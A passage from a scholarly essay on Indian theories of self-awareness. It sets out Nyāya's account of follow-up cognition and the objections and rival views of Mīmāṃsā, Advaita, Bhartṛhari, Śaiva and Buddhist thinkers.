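Besides the eye, the pot and the lasting self, the account needs an inner sense (*manas*). It links the self to the outer senses, and the self also uses it to perceive its own cognitions, desires and pains. The *Nyāyasūtra*, the school's root text, which tradition credits to Gautama, infers the inner sense from the fact that cognitions do not arise together. The woman's eyes, ears and skin may all be in contact with things at once, yet Nyāya holds that she has only one cognition at a time. It explains this by saying that the inner sense is as small as an atom and so can join only one outer sense at any moment. When she seems to see and hear at once, the two cognitions have followed each other too quickly for her to notice the sequence. Gautama compares this to the unbroken circle that people see when someone whirls a burning stick.

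*The Cognitive Model of Anuvyavasāya* (2020) divides the process into five moments, using a pitcher as its example. The sequence for the blue pot is as follows.

| Moment | What happens | Does the judgement "this is a blue pot" exist? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The eye comes into contact with the pot | Not yet |
| 2 | Non-conceptual perception of the pot | Not yet |
| 3 | The judgement "this is a blue pot" arises | Yes |
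| 4 | Non-conceptual inner perception of the judgement | Yes, for the last time |
| 5 | Follow-up cognition: "I see a blue pot" | No |

In moment 2 the woman is acquainted with the thing and its features, but she does not perceive the features as belonging to the thing until moment 3. Nyāya counts the judgement she makes then as a perception, although it is structured like a sentence, with a thing, a feature, and a relation between them.

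The inner sense can reach the judgement because the judgement is a quality of the self. According to Shaw's notes, the inner sense is in contact with the self, and the judgement inheres in the self. Inherence is the bond that Nyāya posits between a substance and its qualities. The eye reaches the pot's colour in the same way, through contact with the pot in which the colour inheres. For Nyāya, then, perceiving one's own seeing is ordinary perception through a different sense and does not require a special faculty of self-knowledge.

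Moment 4 follows from Gaṅgeśa's rule that nobody can perceive a thing as having a feature without already being acquainted with that feature. The follow-up cognition presents the self as having a judgement, so the woman must first be acquainted with the judgement.

A cognition lasts for two moments, the one in which it arises and the next, so the judgement has gone by moment 5, when the follow-up cognition arises. This looks like a serious problem, because Nyāya also holds that the object of a perception is one of its causes. Gaṅgeśa replies that a cause has to exist only in the moment immediately before its effect, which is all that Nyāya's general definition of a cause requires. The judgement still exists in moment 4, so it can cause the follow-up cognition in moment 5.

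The woman's "I see" therefore always comes slightly after her seeing. A Buddhist might object that an awareness of something that has ceased is a memory, not a perception. Nyāya can answer that memory arises from a trace that an earlier cognition left, whereas the judgement itself produces the follow-up cognition. A Sautrāntika Buddhist also cannot easily press the objection, because in that school's theory of perception the external object likewise exists one moment before the cognition it causes.

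### What the follow-up cognition presents

The sentence "I see a blue pot" mentions a self, a seeing and a pot, and Nyāya holds that the follow-up cognition presents all three together. It presents the self as having the judgement and the judgement as being about the pot. The pot's presence is hard to explain because Nyāya requires a connection between a sense and whatever a person perceives through it, and the inner sense has no contact with the pot.

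Nyāya's solution is that the judgement serves as the connection. The inner sense is in contact with the self, in which the judgement inheres, and the judgement is about the pot. As Shaw notes, this works even if the pot is gone when the follow-up cognition arises. Nyāya classes the connection as extraordinary and also uses it to explain how a man can see a piece of sandalwood across the room as fragrant. His memory of the scent connects his eye to a quality that he could otherwise detect only by smell.

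Nyāya philosophers disagreed about whether every follow-up cognition involves such a connection. According to *The Cognitive Model of Anuvyavasāya*, Udayana's account implies that it does, while Gadādhara, a seventeenth-century logician, denied it. Raghunātha Śiromaṇi and Harirāma Tarkavāgīśa went further than Udayana and allowed any inner state with a content to provide the connection. On their view, when the woman thinks "I want that pot", her desire can connect her inner sense to the pot.

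This account adds detail to the realist reply to Dignāga's argument for the twofold appearance. The later cognition includes the pot because it is about a seeing that is about a pot, and neither cognition has to contain a likeness of anything. The extraordinary connection adds little to the reply, and Nyāya needs it mainly because it holds that every perceived thing must have a connection with a sense.

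Gaṅgeśa claimed that a follow-up cognition is never wrong about what the earlier cognition presented, so the woman cannot be mistaken that her judgement presented a pot as blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020) gives as his reason that no material organ stands between the inner sense and the cognition, so nothing corresponds to a diseased eye. This reason is weak by itself, because other sources of error may remain. A better reason comes from the account of the connection. The woman's inner sense reaches the pot only through the judgement, so it has no separate view of the pot that could differ from what the judgement presented.

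### A perception that nobody can introspect

The non-conceptual perception in moment 2 never becomes the object of a follow-up cognition. Nobody reports seeing a pot and its blueness without yet seeing the pot as blue. Kumārila and the tenth-century Nyāya commentator Vācaspati Miśra had thought that such a perception shows its object in a blurred way. *There is Something Wrong with Raw Perception, After All* suggests that Gaṅgeśa was the first Indian philosopher to say that experience gives no evidence of such perception.

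One reason is that the non-conceptual perception must first produce the judgement, and it has gone by the time a person could introspect it. In the five-moment sequence, the non-conceptual perception exists in moments 2 and 3. The judgement arises in moment 3, and only one cognition can arise at a time, so the inner sense could turn to the non-conceptual perception in moment 4 at the earliest. A definite follow-up cognition would then arise in moment 5, and its object would have had to exist in moment 4, but the non-conceptual perception lasts only until moment 3.

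Gaṅgeśa's followers also had a reason that does not depend on counting moments. On their view, cognitions are formless, so the woman can identify her own seeing only by what it presents. She identifies it as the cognition that presents that thing as a blue pot. A non-conceptual perception does not present anything *as* anything, so she has no way to identify it.

Gaṅgeśa therefore has to argue that such perceptions exist. He imagines a child who sees a cow for the first time. She can recognize it as a thing of a certain kind, and could say "that's a cow" if she had the word. People usually classify a thing by a feature they remember, but the child has no memory of cows. She must therefore have perceived the feature of being a cow a moment earlier, without yet applying it to the animal.

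Arindam Chakrabarti, a present-day philosopher of the Nyāya tradition, thinks this confuses a logical requirement with a causal one. Nobody can spell "London" without being acquainted with the letter L, but nobody has to spell L separately beforehand. *There is Something Wrong with Raw Perception, After All* uses the same example against him, on the grounds that one must at least write the L, which is not itself an act of spelling. That is true, but writing the L is the first part of spelling the word, not a separate act before it, so Chakrabarti's point still holds. Vyāsatīrtha had attacked the general rule behind Gaṅgeśa's argument. A memory also presents things as having features, and no earlier awareness of the feature produces it, so Gaṅgeśa cannot claim that all such cognitions need such an awareness.

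The dispute matters here because it shows that Nyāya is willing to accept that a cognition can function without its owner knowing of it. If Gaṅgeśa is right, a cognition that nobody can ever be aware of supplies the content of every first recognition.

### The case for a later perception

The earliest Nyāya texts contain the parts of the theory but not the finished sequence. Gautama defines perception as a cognition that arises from contact between a sense and an object, and that is non-verbal, definite and free of error. According to *Nirvikalpaka Pratyaksha (study)*, his commentator Vātsyāyana explained that the definition leaves out other causes of perception because Gautama was naming only the cause that distinguishes it from inference. Vātsyāyana also counted the inner sense as a sense, so the definition could cover perceptions of one's own mental states.

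Vātsyāyana already uses the word *anuvyavasāya*. He says that in every perception the knower determines the object first through an outer sense and then through the inner sense, and that people whose sense organs are damaged lack the later determination. It is less clear whether he means an awareness of the first cognition or a second, mental grasp of the same object.

Jayanta, who wrote the *Nyāyamañjarī* ("Bouquet of Logic") in the ninth century, used the doctrine against the Buddhists. He held that a cognition does not cognize itself while it is cognizing its object. According to *Indian Logic*, a study of his book, he argued mainly from how cognizing feels at the time. For example, a woman looking for her blue pot on a crowded shelf is aware of pots. The thought that she is seeing them comes later, if at all, and she never notices having seen much of what she sees before she finds the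 right pot.

Examples like this are good evidence that people do not always think about their cognitions, but weaker evidence that cognitions are not aware of themselves, because Dignāga's reflexive awareness is non-conceptual and is not a thought about seeing. He would say that the woman was dimly aware of seeing the other pots but did not attend to it. After Gaṅgeśa, Naiyāyikas could not easily dismiss this reply on the ground that nobody notices such an awareness, since they had come to accept non-conceptual perceptions that nobody notices. They could still ask for an argument that the awareness exists, as Gaṅgeśa had given one for non-conceptual perception.

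Jayanta gave a further reason, which is central to Lee's *Cognition and Meta-cognition* (2022). He held that to cognize something is to grasp, through a causal relation, an object different from the cognition. Nothing can be different from itself, so no cognition can be its own object. The Sarvāstivāda Buddhists had used the same reasoning centuries earlier. A defender of reflexive awareness can again reject the causal premise.

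Nyāya writers also compared a cognition with the eye, which makes a pot visible without being visible itself at that moment. In the same way, a cognition might reveal the pot simply by occurring, without anyone being aware of the cognition. Tatia, in *Vaishali Institute Research Bulletin 1*, objects that the eye does not see anything. It is material and as unconscious as the pot, and only the cognition it helps to produce is aware of the pot. The comparison therefore cannot prove Nyāya's view, because the eye is a means of revealing the pot, whereas the cognition is the revealing itself. It still refutes the argument that whatever helps to reveal a thing must itself be revealed, so anyone who claims this of cognitions alone needs a reason specific to cognitions.

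*Philosophy of the Rāmānuja School of Thought* summarizes another Nyāya argument, reported by Rāmānujācārya, a Vedānta author who defended self-illumination. Things exist whether or not anyone knows them, and people come to know them only under certain conditions. Existing is therefore different from being revealed, and this should hold for a cognition as much as for a pot in a dark room. The argument puts the burden of proof on those who make an exception of cognitions, but it does not rule out an exception. A follower of Dharmakīrti will say that a cognition, unlike a pot, exists only as an awareness.

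Udayana gave the theory its mature framework by merging Nyāya with its sister school Vaiśeṣika, whose account of substances, qualities and inherence explains how a cognition belongs to a self and how the inner sense reaches it. He also worked out, moment by moment, the sequence from a cognition to the further cognition that knows it. Vardhamāna, Gaṅgeśa's son, did the same about three centuries later.

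### Gaṅgeśa's arguments against self-illumination

Gaṅgeśa taught in Mithilā, in north-eastern India, in the fourteenth century. His one major work, the *Tattvacintāmaṇi* (often called the *Jewel*), has a chapter on each of the four means of knowledge. In the chapter on perception, he argues against the followers of Prabhākara, who held that a single cognition presents its object, its owner and itself. He rejects their claim that the first cognition of a pot already contains the thought "I know this".

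He argues first that no sense could have put the woman's knowing there, because her eye is in contact with the pot but not with her knowing. Tarkatīrtha, who develops the same thought without crediting it to Gaṅgeśa, says that some fact must explain why a cognition has the object it has. Otherwise, anything could be the object of any cognition. A pot becomes the object of a seeing because the eye is in contact with it. When someone infers fire on a mountain, the fire is an object of the inference because she knows that smoke never occurs without it, and the mountain is an object because she knows that the smoke is there. No such fact makes a seeing an object of itself, since the eye cannot be in contact with a seeing.

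A defender of self-illumination can also propose that a cognition becomes an object of perception either through contact with a sense or by being identical with the cognition that perceives it. Tarkatīrtha replies that everyone agrees contact makes things objects of perception, but only one party accepts that identity does, so an impartial judge should accept only contact. Tarkatīrtha adds that contact alone is a simpler condition than contact or identity.

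These replies work only if there is no separate evidence that cognitions are aware of themselves. If there is, the theory with one condition is simple because it leaves something out. Nyāya also does not clearly posit fewer things overall. To explain "I see a blue pot", it needs an additional cognition, an inner sense to produce it, and, at least for Udayana, an extraordinary connection to the pot.

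Gaṅgeśa's other argument is more original. The thought "I know this" presents the self as having a cognition of this pot. By his rule, the woman can perceive herself as having a feature only if she was already acquainted with that feature. But if the first cognition revealed itself, she could not have been acquainted with it beforehand, because it did not yet exist. She can think "I know this" only after the cognition has occurred and she has become acquainted with it, as Nyāya holds.

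If the rule holds, the argument works against the followers of Prabhākara, who claim that the first cognition contains the whole structured thought. But Vyāsatīrtha attacked that rule, and if memory is a true exception to it, self-awareness might be another. The argument also does not refute Dignāga, who holds that the reflexive awareness in the woman's seeing is free of concepts and does not present anyone as having anything. He would agree that the thought "I know this" comes later. Gaṅgeśa's argument shows only that this later thought needs an earlier acquaintance with the seeing. It does not settle his disagreement with Dignāga about whether that acquaintance belongs to the seeing or to the next cognition.

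Tarkatīrtha also discusses desire, which his opponents say a person knows only through a cognition of it. To the objection that a desire should reveal itself if a cognition can, they reply that speaking about or acting on anything depends on a cognition, so a desire needs a cognition to reveal it, but a cognition doesn't need a further one. Nyāya treats the two alike, holding that a desire or a cognition first occurs and a person then perceives it. This theory is more uniform than the one Tarkatīrtha describes, but not more uniform than Dignāga's, in which the awareness of desire is also reflexive.

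Defenders of self-illumination offered a formal proof that a person can make use of a cognition without needing another cognition to reveal it. Their reason was that it is a cognition, and anything that needs another cognition to reveal it, such as a pot, is not a cognition. "Making use" includes saying "I understand what you said." Tarkatīrtha replies with counterexamples. A reader who finishes a book and says that its author is wise is making use of the author's cognitions, and she can do so only because she has inferred them. A man who says that he once saw a blue pot depends on a memory of seeing it.

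The proof's defenders can restrict the thesis to a person's own present cognitions. But the reason they give, that these are cognitions, also applies to the author's cognitions, which do need another cognition, so it does not guarantee the conclusion. They can also restrict the reason to being a present cognition of that person. According to Shaw's notes, Nyāya answers that the reason then only repeats the description of the subject, and a hearer learns nothing from being told that a person's present cognition is a present cognition of that person. The proof therefore fails, but the view could still be true, because the failure of a general claim about all cognitions does not settle whether the woman's present seeing reveals itself to her.

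### Knowing the seeing and knowing that it is true

The follow-up cognition lets the woman know that she had a cognition of a pot as blue, but not whether the pot is blue. Nyāya separates the two because it is realist about truth. *On the Presentational Unity of Knowing in Nyāya* explains that, for Gaṅgeśa, an error presents a real feature in a real thing that lacks it. If a white pot looks blue under blue light, the pot and the colour blue both exist, but the pot is not blue. The follow-up cognition correctly presents the thing, the feature and the relation as the judgement presented them. Whether the pot really is blue depends on the pot, and she cannot find that out by looking inward.

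Gaṅgeśa defended this separation against Mīmāṃsā by pointing to doubt. If a true cognition's correctness became known along with the cognition, nobody could doubt a true perception, yet people do. The woman may correctly see a blue pot in good light and still wonder whether the light is misleading her. She settles the matter by a further inference, either from successful action, as the thirsty man does, or from signs that the cognition came from a genuine means of knowledge. Gaṅgeśa allows that some cases leave almost no room for a check, such as seeing a small fruit in the palm of one's hand.

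A follow-up cognition can be correct even when the cognition it is about is mistaken. A man with hepatitis may see a wall as yellow while knowing that it is white. His follow-up cognition, "I see a yellow wall", is correct about how he sees the wall. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaṅgeśa used such cases against the followers of Prabhākara, who explained an illusion as two cognitions, a perception and a memory, whose difference the person fails to notice. Gaṅgeśa thought that in introspection we find a single cognition, which presents a thing as having a feature it lacks.

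The follow-up cognition also helps a person check the first one by showing what kind of cognition it was. If she doubts something she saw, she can check the lighting and her eyesight. If she inferred it, she can ask whether what she took for smoke was mist, and if somebody told her, whether the speaker was honest and well informed. Further examination may show that she was wrong about the kind and had, for instance, inferred what she thought she saw. So Gaṅgeśa's claim that introspection cannot err applies to what a cognition presented, not to where it came from.

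### Citsukha's objection about the sequence

Citsukha, a thirteenth-century philosopher of Advaita Vedānta, attacked the theory at its weakest point, the interval between a cognition and the perception of it, with an argument that Tatia calls novel. In his *Tattvapradīpikā*, he assumes that every new cognition needs a new contact between the inner sense and the self, and he lists the steps that Nyāya's own physics requires for that contact. The inner sense begins to move as the cognition of the pot arises. It then separates from where it was, the old contact ends, a new contact forms, and finally the next cognition arises. He concludes that a cognition arising so many moments later cannot directly grasp the earlier one.

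If Citsukha's count is right, Gaṅgeśa's principle about causes does not save the theory. The judgement "this is a blue pot" arises in moment 3 and lasts through moment 4. With Citsukha's steps added, the inner sense separates in moment 4, the old contact ends in moment 5, the new one forms in moment 6, and the next cognition arises in moment 7. The judgement would have to exist in moment 6 to cause that cognition, but it ends with moment 4. If a non-conceptual inner perception must come first, the follow-up cognition arises even later.

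Citsukha had his own reason for insisting on directness, which was his definition of the self-revealing. *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2* reports that he defined it as what people are entitled to call immediate although it is not the object of any cognition. A later perception of a seeing meets neither condition, because it arrives after the seeing has vanished and makes the seeing its object.

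Nyāya's best reply is to deny that the inner sense has to move. To see the pot, the woman needs her inner sense to be in contact with both her eye and her self, but to perceive the judgement she needs only the contact with her self. That contact helped to produce the judgement, and Shaw's notes class it as the kind of cause that lasts as long as its effect. It therefore still exists in moment 4, when the inner perception of the judgement begins. Citsukha's count applies when the inner sense has to leave one outer sense for another, as when the woman stops looking at the pot and listens to a bell.

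He could answer that the same contact cannot produce two different cognitions. But Nyāya never said that the contact alone produces a cognition. The object of a perception is also one of its causes, and the judgement exists in moments 3 and 4 but did not exist in moment 2. Because the causes differ, a different cognition can follow without a new contact.

This answer meets the objection about the sequence, but it makes self-knowledge depend on what happens in a single moment. If the bell draws the woman's inner sense to her ear in moment 4, she will never perceive that seeing of the pot. Nyāya accepts this consequence, but Dignāga cannot, because on his theory she could not see the pot without being aware of seeing it.

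## Mīmāṃsā, Vedānta and Śaiva answers

Kumārila agreed with Nyāya that the woman's seeing of the blue pot is not aware of itself, but held that she can only infer it, because nobody ever perceives a cognition. Prabhākara, also a Mīmāṃsā philosopher, held that every cognition reveals itself. A third, Murāri Miśra, sided with Nyāya and said that a later cognition presents the seeing together with the pot and the self. Mascarello cites the philosopher Bimal Krishna Matilal, who divides Indian theories by whether a person knows a cognition through that cognition itself, through a further perception, or through an inference. Each of these views had a defender within Mīmāṃsā.

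### Kumārila: inferring the seeing from the pot

Kumārila treats cognizing as an act of the self, and an act can have its result in something else. *Outlines of Indian Philosophy* compares it with cooking, which the cook does but which makes the rice soft. When the woman sees the pot, the result is likewise in the pot, which acquires the feature of being known (*jñātatā*, or "knownness"). She is aware of the pot as having this feature and infers the act that produced it. As a proof, the inference runs:

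- Thesis: a cognition of this pot has arisen in me.
- Reason: the pot is now known, and before it was not.
- Example: rice that was hard and is now soft, which somebody must have cooked.

Jayanta suspected that fear of Buddhist idealism motivated this theory. The idealist's argument starts from a cognition that bears the pot's form, so it cannot begin if the woman knows the pot first and only then infers her cognition from it.

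The inference looks circular, however. The followers of Prabhākara asked what sign she could be using. The pot's existence is not a sign of any cognition, because pots also exist in empty rooms. Its being known would be a sign, but that just means somebody has a cognition of it, so she would already have to know what she is trying to prove. She can infer fire from smoke because she can see the smoke without knowing anything about the fire.

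A Bhāṭṭa can reply that knownness is a separate feature of the pot, which the woman notices before she thinks of any cognition, just as she can feel that rice is soft without wondering who cooked it. This removes the circle, but Dignāga's tests also require a known case in which the reason and the thing to be proved occurred together. The woman has never perceived a cognition, so she cannot have observed one together with knownness. She might rely on the general rule that a change in a thing requires an act, which the cooking example supports, but this would show only that something had acted on the pot, not that it was her cognition.

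*History of Indian Philosophy* describes knownness differently, as a mental state such as "I am aware of the jug". A perceiver who started from that state would have nothing left to infer. *Karma Mimansa* attributes to Kumārila another version of the inference, which starts from the relation between the self and the object. This relation implies that the self has acted, and the action is the cognition. This version does not need a strange new quality in the pot, but the perceiver must still be aware that the pot is related to *her*, and it is hard to see how she could be without being aware of seeing it.

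According to *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 2*, Citsukha, the Advaita critic of Nyāya, asked how a present cognition could produce a quality in an object that no longer exists. Someone can think today about a pot that broke last year, but no pot remains to acquire the quality of being known.

Jain philosophers objected to both the Bhāṭṭas and Nyāya. In *Syadvada Manjari* (translated by F. W. Thomas), Mallishenacharya comments on a verse that says awareness reveals both itself and its object, since otherwise nobody could speak of an object. This argument, like the circularity charge, assumes that a person cannot treat an object as known without being aware of knowing it.

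Kumārila held that each person knows the self through an "I-cognition" (*ahampratyaya*), and he used Buddhist arguments to dismiss Nyāya's inferences to a self. *Is I-cognition for Kumārila a kind of perception?* (2026) argues that he counted this cognition as perception through the inner sense. On this reading, when the woman says "I see a blue pot", she perceives the pot and the "I" but infers the seeing.

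Kumārila's view that the self perceives itself conflicted with his own argument against Yogācāra that a single thing cannot be both perceiver and perceived. Watson traces how Mīmāṃsā authors tried to resolve this conflict in a study of Jayanta's chapter on the self. Kumārila answered that the self perceives its own nature as a substance by means of its cognition, which is one of its properties. Jayanta objected that the self would then perceive only a part of itself that is no more a perceiver than a pot is.

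Umbeka, a commentator on Kumārila, proposed that when someone perceives herself seeing a pot, she perceives her power to cognize as occupied with the pot, and the same power without this limitation does the perceiving. "I perceive a pot" would then mean "I perceive myself perceiving a pot". Jayanta thought this could deceive only the simple-minded. The proposal also nearly contradicts Kumārila's view that nobody perceives a cognition, because a power to cognize that is at work on a pot is hard to distinguish from a seeing of the pot.

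### Prabhākara: one cognition reveals three things

Prabhākara's followers avoided the conflict by denying that the self is ever an object. In their view, every cognition reveals its object, itself and the knower at once. Jayanta reports that in their analysis of "I am perceiving a pot", "pot" stands for the object, "I" for the self and "am perceiving" for the consciousness, and all three appear together.

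On the usual account of the school, only the cognition is self-luminous. The self is not conscious by nature and depends on a cognition to reveal it, just as the pot does, but the pot appears as what the woman sees and the self only as the one who sees. When she has no cognitions, nothing reveals her self to her.

Prabhākara wrote that "consciousness is experienced as consciousness, not as an object of consciousness". His commentator Śālikanātha explained that calling a cognition "perceptible" means only that it is not beyond our awareness, not that the inner sense or any other sense reaches it. The school could still allow that we infer a cognition has occurred, but held that the inference indicates the cognition's presence without making anyone directly aware of it. Watson quotes Śālikanātha as "in complete agreement" with his Buddhist opponents that all cognitions have self-awareness and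 that this is a kind of perception, but he disagreed with them about whether anyone owns the cognition.

Jayanta ridiculed the idea that the self could be "not perceived" and yet "not beyond our awareness", and said it would fool children but not logicians. His objection assumes that people can be aware of something only by having it as an object, which Prabhākara's followers reject. He also complained that they posited two self-luminous things, a self and a consciousness, when one would be enough. Watson leaves open whether any of them described the self this way or whether Jayanta extended to it what they had said of consciousness. His complaint fails if they held that only cognition is self-luminous.

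Prabhākara's theory is harder to defend on the "I". Defenders of I-cognition pointed out that people often think just "this is a pot", without thinking of themselves. Prabhākara's followers can answer that someone who sees a pot appears to herself as the perceiver without using the word or concept "I". But then the sentence "I am perceiving a pot" is poor evidence for their theory, since its three parts may belong to a later thought.

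### Advaita: consciousness is never an object

Advaita Vedānta identifies the self with self-luminous consciousness rather than positing both. Ram-Prasad's *Situating the Elusive Self of Advaita Vedānta* contrasts this with Nyāya and Mīmāṃsā, which hold that there are many selves and that each has consciousness as a quality. Advaita holds that there is ultimately only one self, which it calls *brahman* and regards as the basis of all reality. On this view, an individual mind constructs the "I" who is tired or comes from a certain village.

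Advaita therefore holds that the woman's seeing does not reveal itself, but that she needs no second seeing to reveal it, because a consciousness that was already present does so. Her seeing is a passing state of her mind, and on this view such states seem conscious only because consciousness is reflected in them, as the moon is in water. *Self Luminosity of Consciousness* (2022) cites an Advaita text, the *Pañcadaśī*, according to which the reflected consciousness reveals the jar, while the underlying consciousness reveals that the jar is known.

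Citsukha was probably the first to define self-luminosity formally. He rejected ten definitions before settling on an eleventh, *avedyatve sati aparokṣa-vyavahāra-yogyatvam*, which says that something is self-luminous if it is fit to be treated as immediate while not being an object of cognition.

The phrase *avedyatve sati*, "while not being an object of cognition", excludes things such as pots. People ordinarily treat a pot in front of them as immediately present, so immediacy alone would not distinguish consciousness from the pot.

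*Aparokṣa-vyavahāra*, "treating as immediate", refers to how people speak and act when they take something to be directly present. Without this clause, a stone on the seabed that nobody ever cognizes would count as self-luminous.

*Yogyatvam*, "fitness", allows for times when nobody is speaking of consciousness or acting on it, just as a fire with nothing to burn is still able to burn things. An objector replied that fitness is a property, and that Advaita itself holds that pure consciousness has no properties. Citsukha answered that he meant only that fitness is never absolutely absent from consciousness, and that people speak of it as a property because language works that way.

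Desires caused Citsukha more trouble. The woman does not cognize her desire for the pot as she cognizes the pot, yet she treats the desire as immediate, so it seems to meet the definition. Advaitins reply that the mind illusorily imposes desires on consciousness, so desires are not really fit to be called immediate. But they say the same of pots, and if pots are not fit either, the first clause has nothing to exclude. Citsukha answered that pots lose their immediacy only at liberation, so the clause is needed until then. He was judging pots by ordinary experience but desires by ultimate truth. He would have done better to say that the desire is an object for the underlying consciousness, as other mental states are, so the first clause excludes it.

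A later philosopher, Vijñānabhikṣu, rejected the definition. *A History of Indian Philosophy Volume 3* (Dasgupta, 1940) reports his reasons: the Upaniṣads never define self-luminosity this way, and the definition does not follow from the word's etymology. The first reason matters to a Vedānta author who claims scriptural support, but neither bears on whether anything meets the definition.

Citsukha argued that consciousness is self-luminous because it is consciousness, unlike a jar. He could not give a positive example, because every case of consciousness is already part of what he was trying to prove. His opponents parodied the proof with "a jar is self-luminous because it is a jar". Advaitins replied that perception plainly reveals jars. That is true, but the proof then works only if one already has reason to think that nothing else reveals consciousness.

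No one had shown that a thing could be immediate without being an object of cognition. Citsukha argued that being knowable is a property, that every property is absent from something, and that something must therefore be unknowable. Nyāya philosophers would not accept this, since they hold that everything is knowable.

His appeal to experience is more persuasive. A person who has just seen something, if asked whether she saw it, says firmly and without hesitation that she did. Nyāya can explain her confidence by a follow-up cognition that arises at once, but it then has to explain why she never seems to be asked in the interval before that cognition, when she would not yet know that she had seen anything.

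Citsukha thought his view differed from the Buddhist one. He held that when a person says she knows that she knows a jug, she is aware of the jug and not of her awareness. He reasoned that if an awareness could be an object, the self could know itself as an object, which he regarded as a Buddhist doctrine.

### Bhartṛhari: what a second cognition misses

Bhartṛhari, a grammarian whose work Dignāga knew, had already claimed that a cognition is never an object. He did so while discussing universals, such as the common feature that makes many things pots. *Studies on Bhartṛhari and the Pratyabhijñā* translates the verses with Helārāja's commentary. Bhartṛhari writes that one cognition does not apprehend another, just as one light does not illuminate another. Helārāja explains that a cognition differs from inert things because it reveals them, and that it would itself be inert if another cognition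 had to reveal it.

Bhartṛhari adds that the cognition "this is the cognition of a pot" differs from the cognition of the pot. Helārāja offers several explanations, the best of which compares thinking about one's own cognition to thinking about someone else's. A woman can say of a man across the room, "he had a cognition of a pot". She identifies his cognition correctly, but it is not present to her as it is to him. Helārāja says that when she thinks about her own seeing, she likewise learns only that it was some knowledge of a pot, and that what made it conscious does not appear in the second cognition.

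The comparison supports a weaker claim than Bhartṛhari's. It shows that thinking about a seeing differs from having it, and that the thought may leave something out. Nyāya philosophers can accept that difference, since they never said that the follow-up cognition repeats the seeing. The comparison does not show that the woman cannot think about her seeing at all, and her thought about the man's cognition suggests that she can.

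Bhartṛhari also disagreed with Dignāga about language. A person hurrying along a path feels grass and clods of earth underfoot without paying attention to them, and may be able to describe them later. Bhartṛhari inferred that even this faint cognition contains the seed of words. *Studies on Bhartṛhari and the Pratyabhijñā* concludes that for him a cognition is always luminous by nature but becomes aware of itself only in certain conditions.

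### The Śaivas: from reflexive awareness to a lasting self

In tenth-century Kashmir, Utpaladeva combined this claim with the Buddhist one, although his teacher, Somānanda, had despised Bhartṛhari. If every cognition is self-luminous and none can be the object of another, then the momentary cognitions in a series have no access to one another. Yet people connect their cognitions, most obviously in memory. Utpaladeva concluded that the cognitions must belong to one lasting consciousness, the self.

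His commentator Abhinavagupta, as Timalsina notes, accepted Dharmakīrti's view that consciousness is reflexive but rejected his view that it is momentary. Abhinavagupta argued that self-awareness always goes with "I" and inert things always with "this". Making a cognition the object of another would treat it as a "this", which contradicts its nature. The Śaivas therefore accused the Buddhists of contradicting themselves by calling cognitions self-luminous while also letting one part of a cognition have another part as its object.

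A follower of Dignāga can reject the first step of Utpaladeva's argument, because Dignāga held that a later cognition does have an earlier one as its object. Utpaladeva needs Bhartṛhari's strong claim, but the example of other people's minds supports only the weak one.

Rāmakaṇṭha, of a different Śaiva school, Śaiva Siddhānta, argued more directly for a lasting self. Watson sets out how close he was to the Buddhists. Unlike Nyāya, he held that the self is consciousness, so consciousness needs no owner. He also agreed with Dharmakīrti's followers that reflexive awareness is free of concepts and cannot be mistaken. They disagreed only about whether consciousness is momentary, which he proposed to settle by attending to reflexive awareness. A person sees a pot, then a cloth, and then feels a pain. The objects change, but the perceiver seems to be the same throughout, and the person never detects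 a break. Rāmakaṇṭha concluded that the perceiver must last, since this awareness cannot be mistaken.

The Buddhist in Rāmakaṇṭha's text admits that we seem to last but denies that this is reflexive awareness. Many momentary perceivers follow one another quickly, each very like the one before, and the mind imposes the concept of a single lasting thing on them. A calm river similarly looks like one motionless thing, though different water is always passing. Watson develops four replies from Rāmakaṇṭha's arguments:

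1. People mistake mother-of-pearl for silver only because they have experienced silver. If everything is momentary, nobody has ever experienced anything lasting from which to get the concept.
2. The Buddhist has to explain why a false impression of lasting so completely hides a correct awareness of being momentary.
3. The river misleads someone who is looking at something else, whereas here consciousness would be mistaken about itself. Dharmakīrti's followers say that this cannot happen.
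4. If the sense of being one lasting perceiver is not reflexive awareness, it is unclear what is, because nobody notices going out of existence at every moment.

The third reply is the weakest. The thought "I have lasted" is about earlier moments of consciousness as well as the present one, so it could be mistaken even if a cognition's awareness of itself is not. The first reply is stronger, but a Buddhist could say that people form the concept of lasting by overlooking the differences between similar moments.

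Rāmakaṇṭha's evidence also has a flaw. An intermittent consciousness would not exist during the gaps and could never detect them, so the woman would find no break whether or not there were any. But this does not help the Buddhist answer the fourth reply, because a cognition that is aware only of itself cannot observe its own end either. To answer it, Dharmakīrti's school needs its separate arguments for momentariness, which are based on what it takes for a thing to have effects.

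Rāmakaṇṭha accepted I-cognition too, but thought it depended on reflexive awareness. One objection is that "I" might be a single concept covering many perceivers, just as the singular word "forest" refers to many trees. He answered that reflexive awareness presents a single perceiver, which is the point the Buddhist disputes.

A standard objection to reflexive awareness was that nothing can act on itself. Rāmakaṇṭha accepted this principle, but took it to confirm that consciousness appears to itself only as the perceiver, never as something it perceives.

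| Position | Does a cognition reveal itself? | Can it be an object? | Does it reveal a self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignāga and Dharmakīrti | Yes | Yes, of a later cognition such as a memory | No, there is no lasting self |
| Nyāya | No | Yes, usually of a follow-up cognition | No, but the follow-up cognition does |
| Kumārila | No | Only of an inference, never of a perception | No, a separate I-cognition does |
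| Prabhākara | Yes | Not of a perception, though an inference can indicate it | Yes, as the knower |
| Advaita Vedānta | Consciousness does, but a passing mental state does not | Consciousness cannot, but a mental state can | The self is the consciousness that reveals the mental state |
| Bhartṛhari | Yes, by its luminous nature | No | His verses on cognition do not argue for one |
| Utpaladeva | Yes | No | Yes, a lasting self |
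| Rāmakaṇṭha | Yes | Not in reflexive awareness, but I-cognition makes consciousness an object | Yes, the self is the lasting consciousness |
| Candrakīrti and Śāntideva | No | Only of a different cognition | No, there is no lasting self |

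## Madhyamaka: a blade cannot cut itself

Madhyamaka Buddhists used the principle that nothing can act on itself, which Rāmakaṇṭha accepted, against other Buddhists. Śāntideva does so in an exchange with an opponent in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a Sanskrit poem about the training of a bodhisattva, someone who seeks awakening for the benefit of all beings. The exchange is in the ninth chapter, on wisdom, at verses 9.16 to 9.25 (some editions number verse 9.25 as 9.26).

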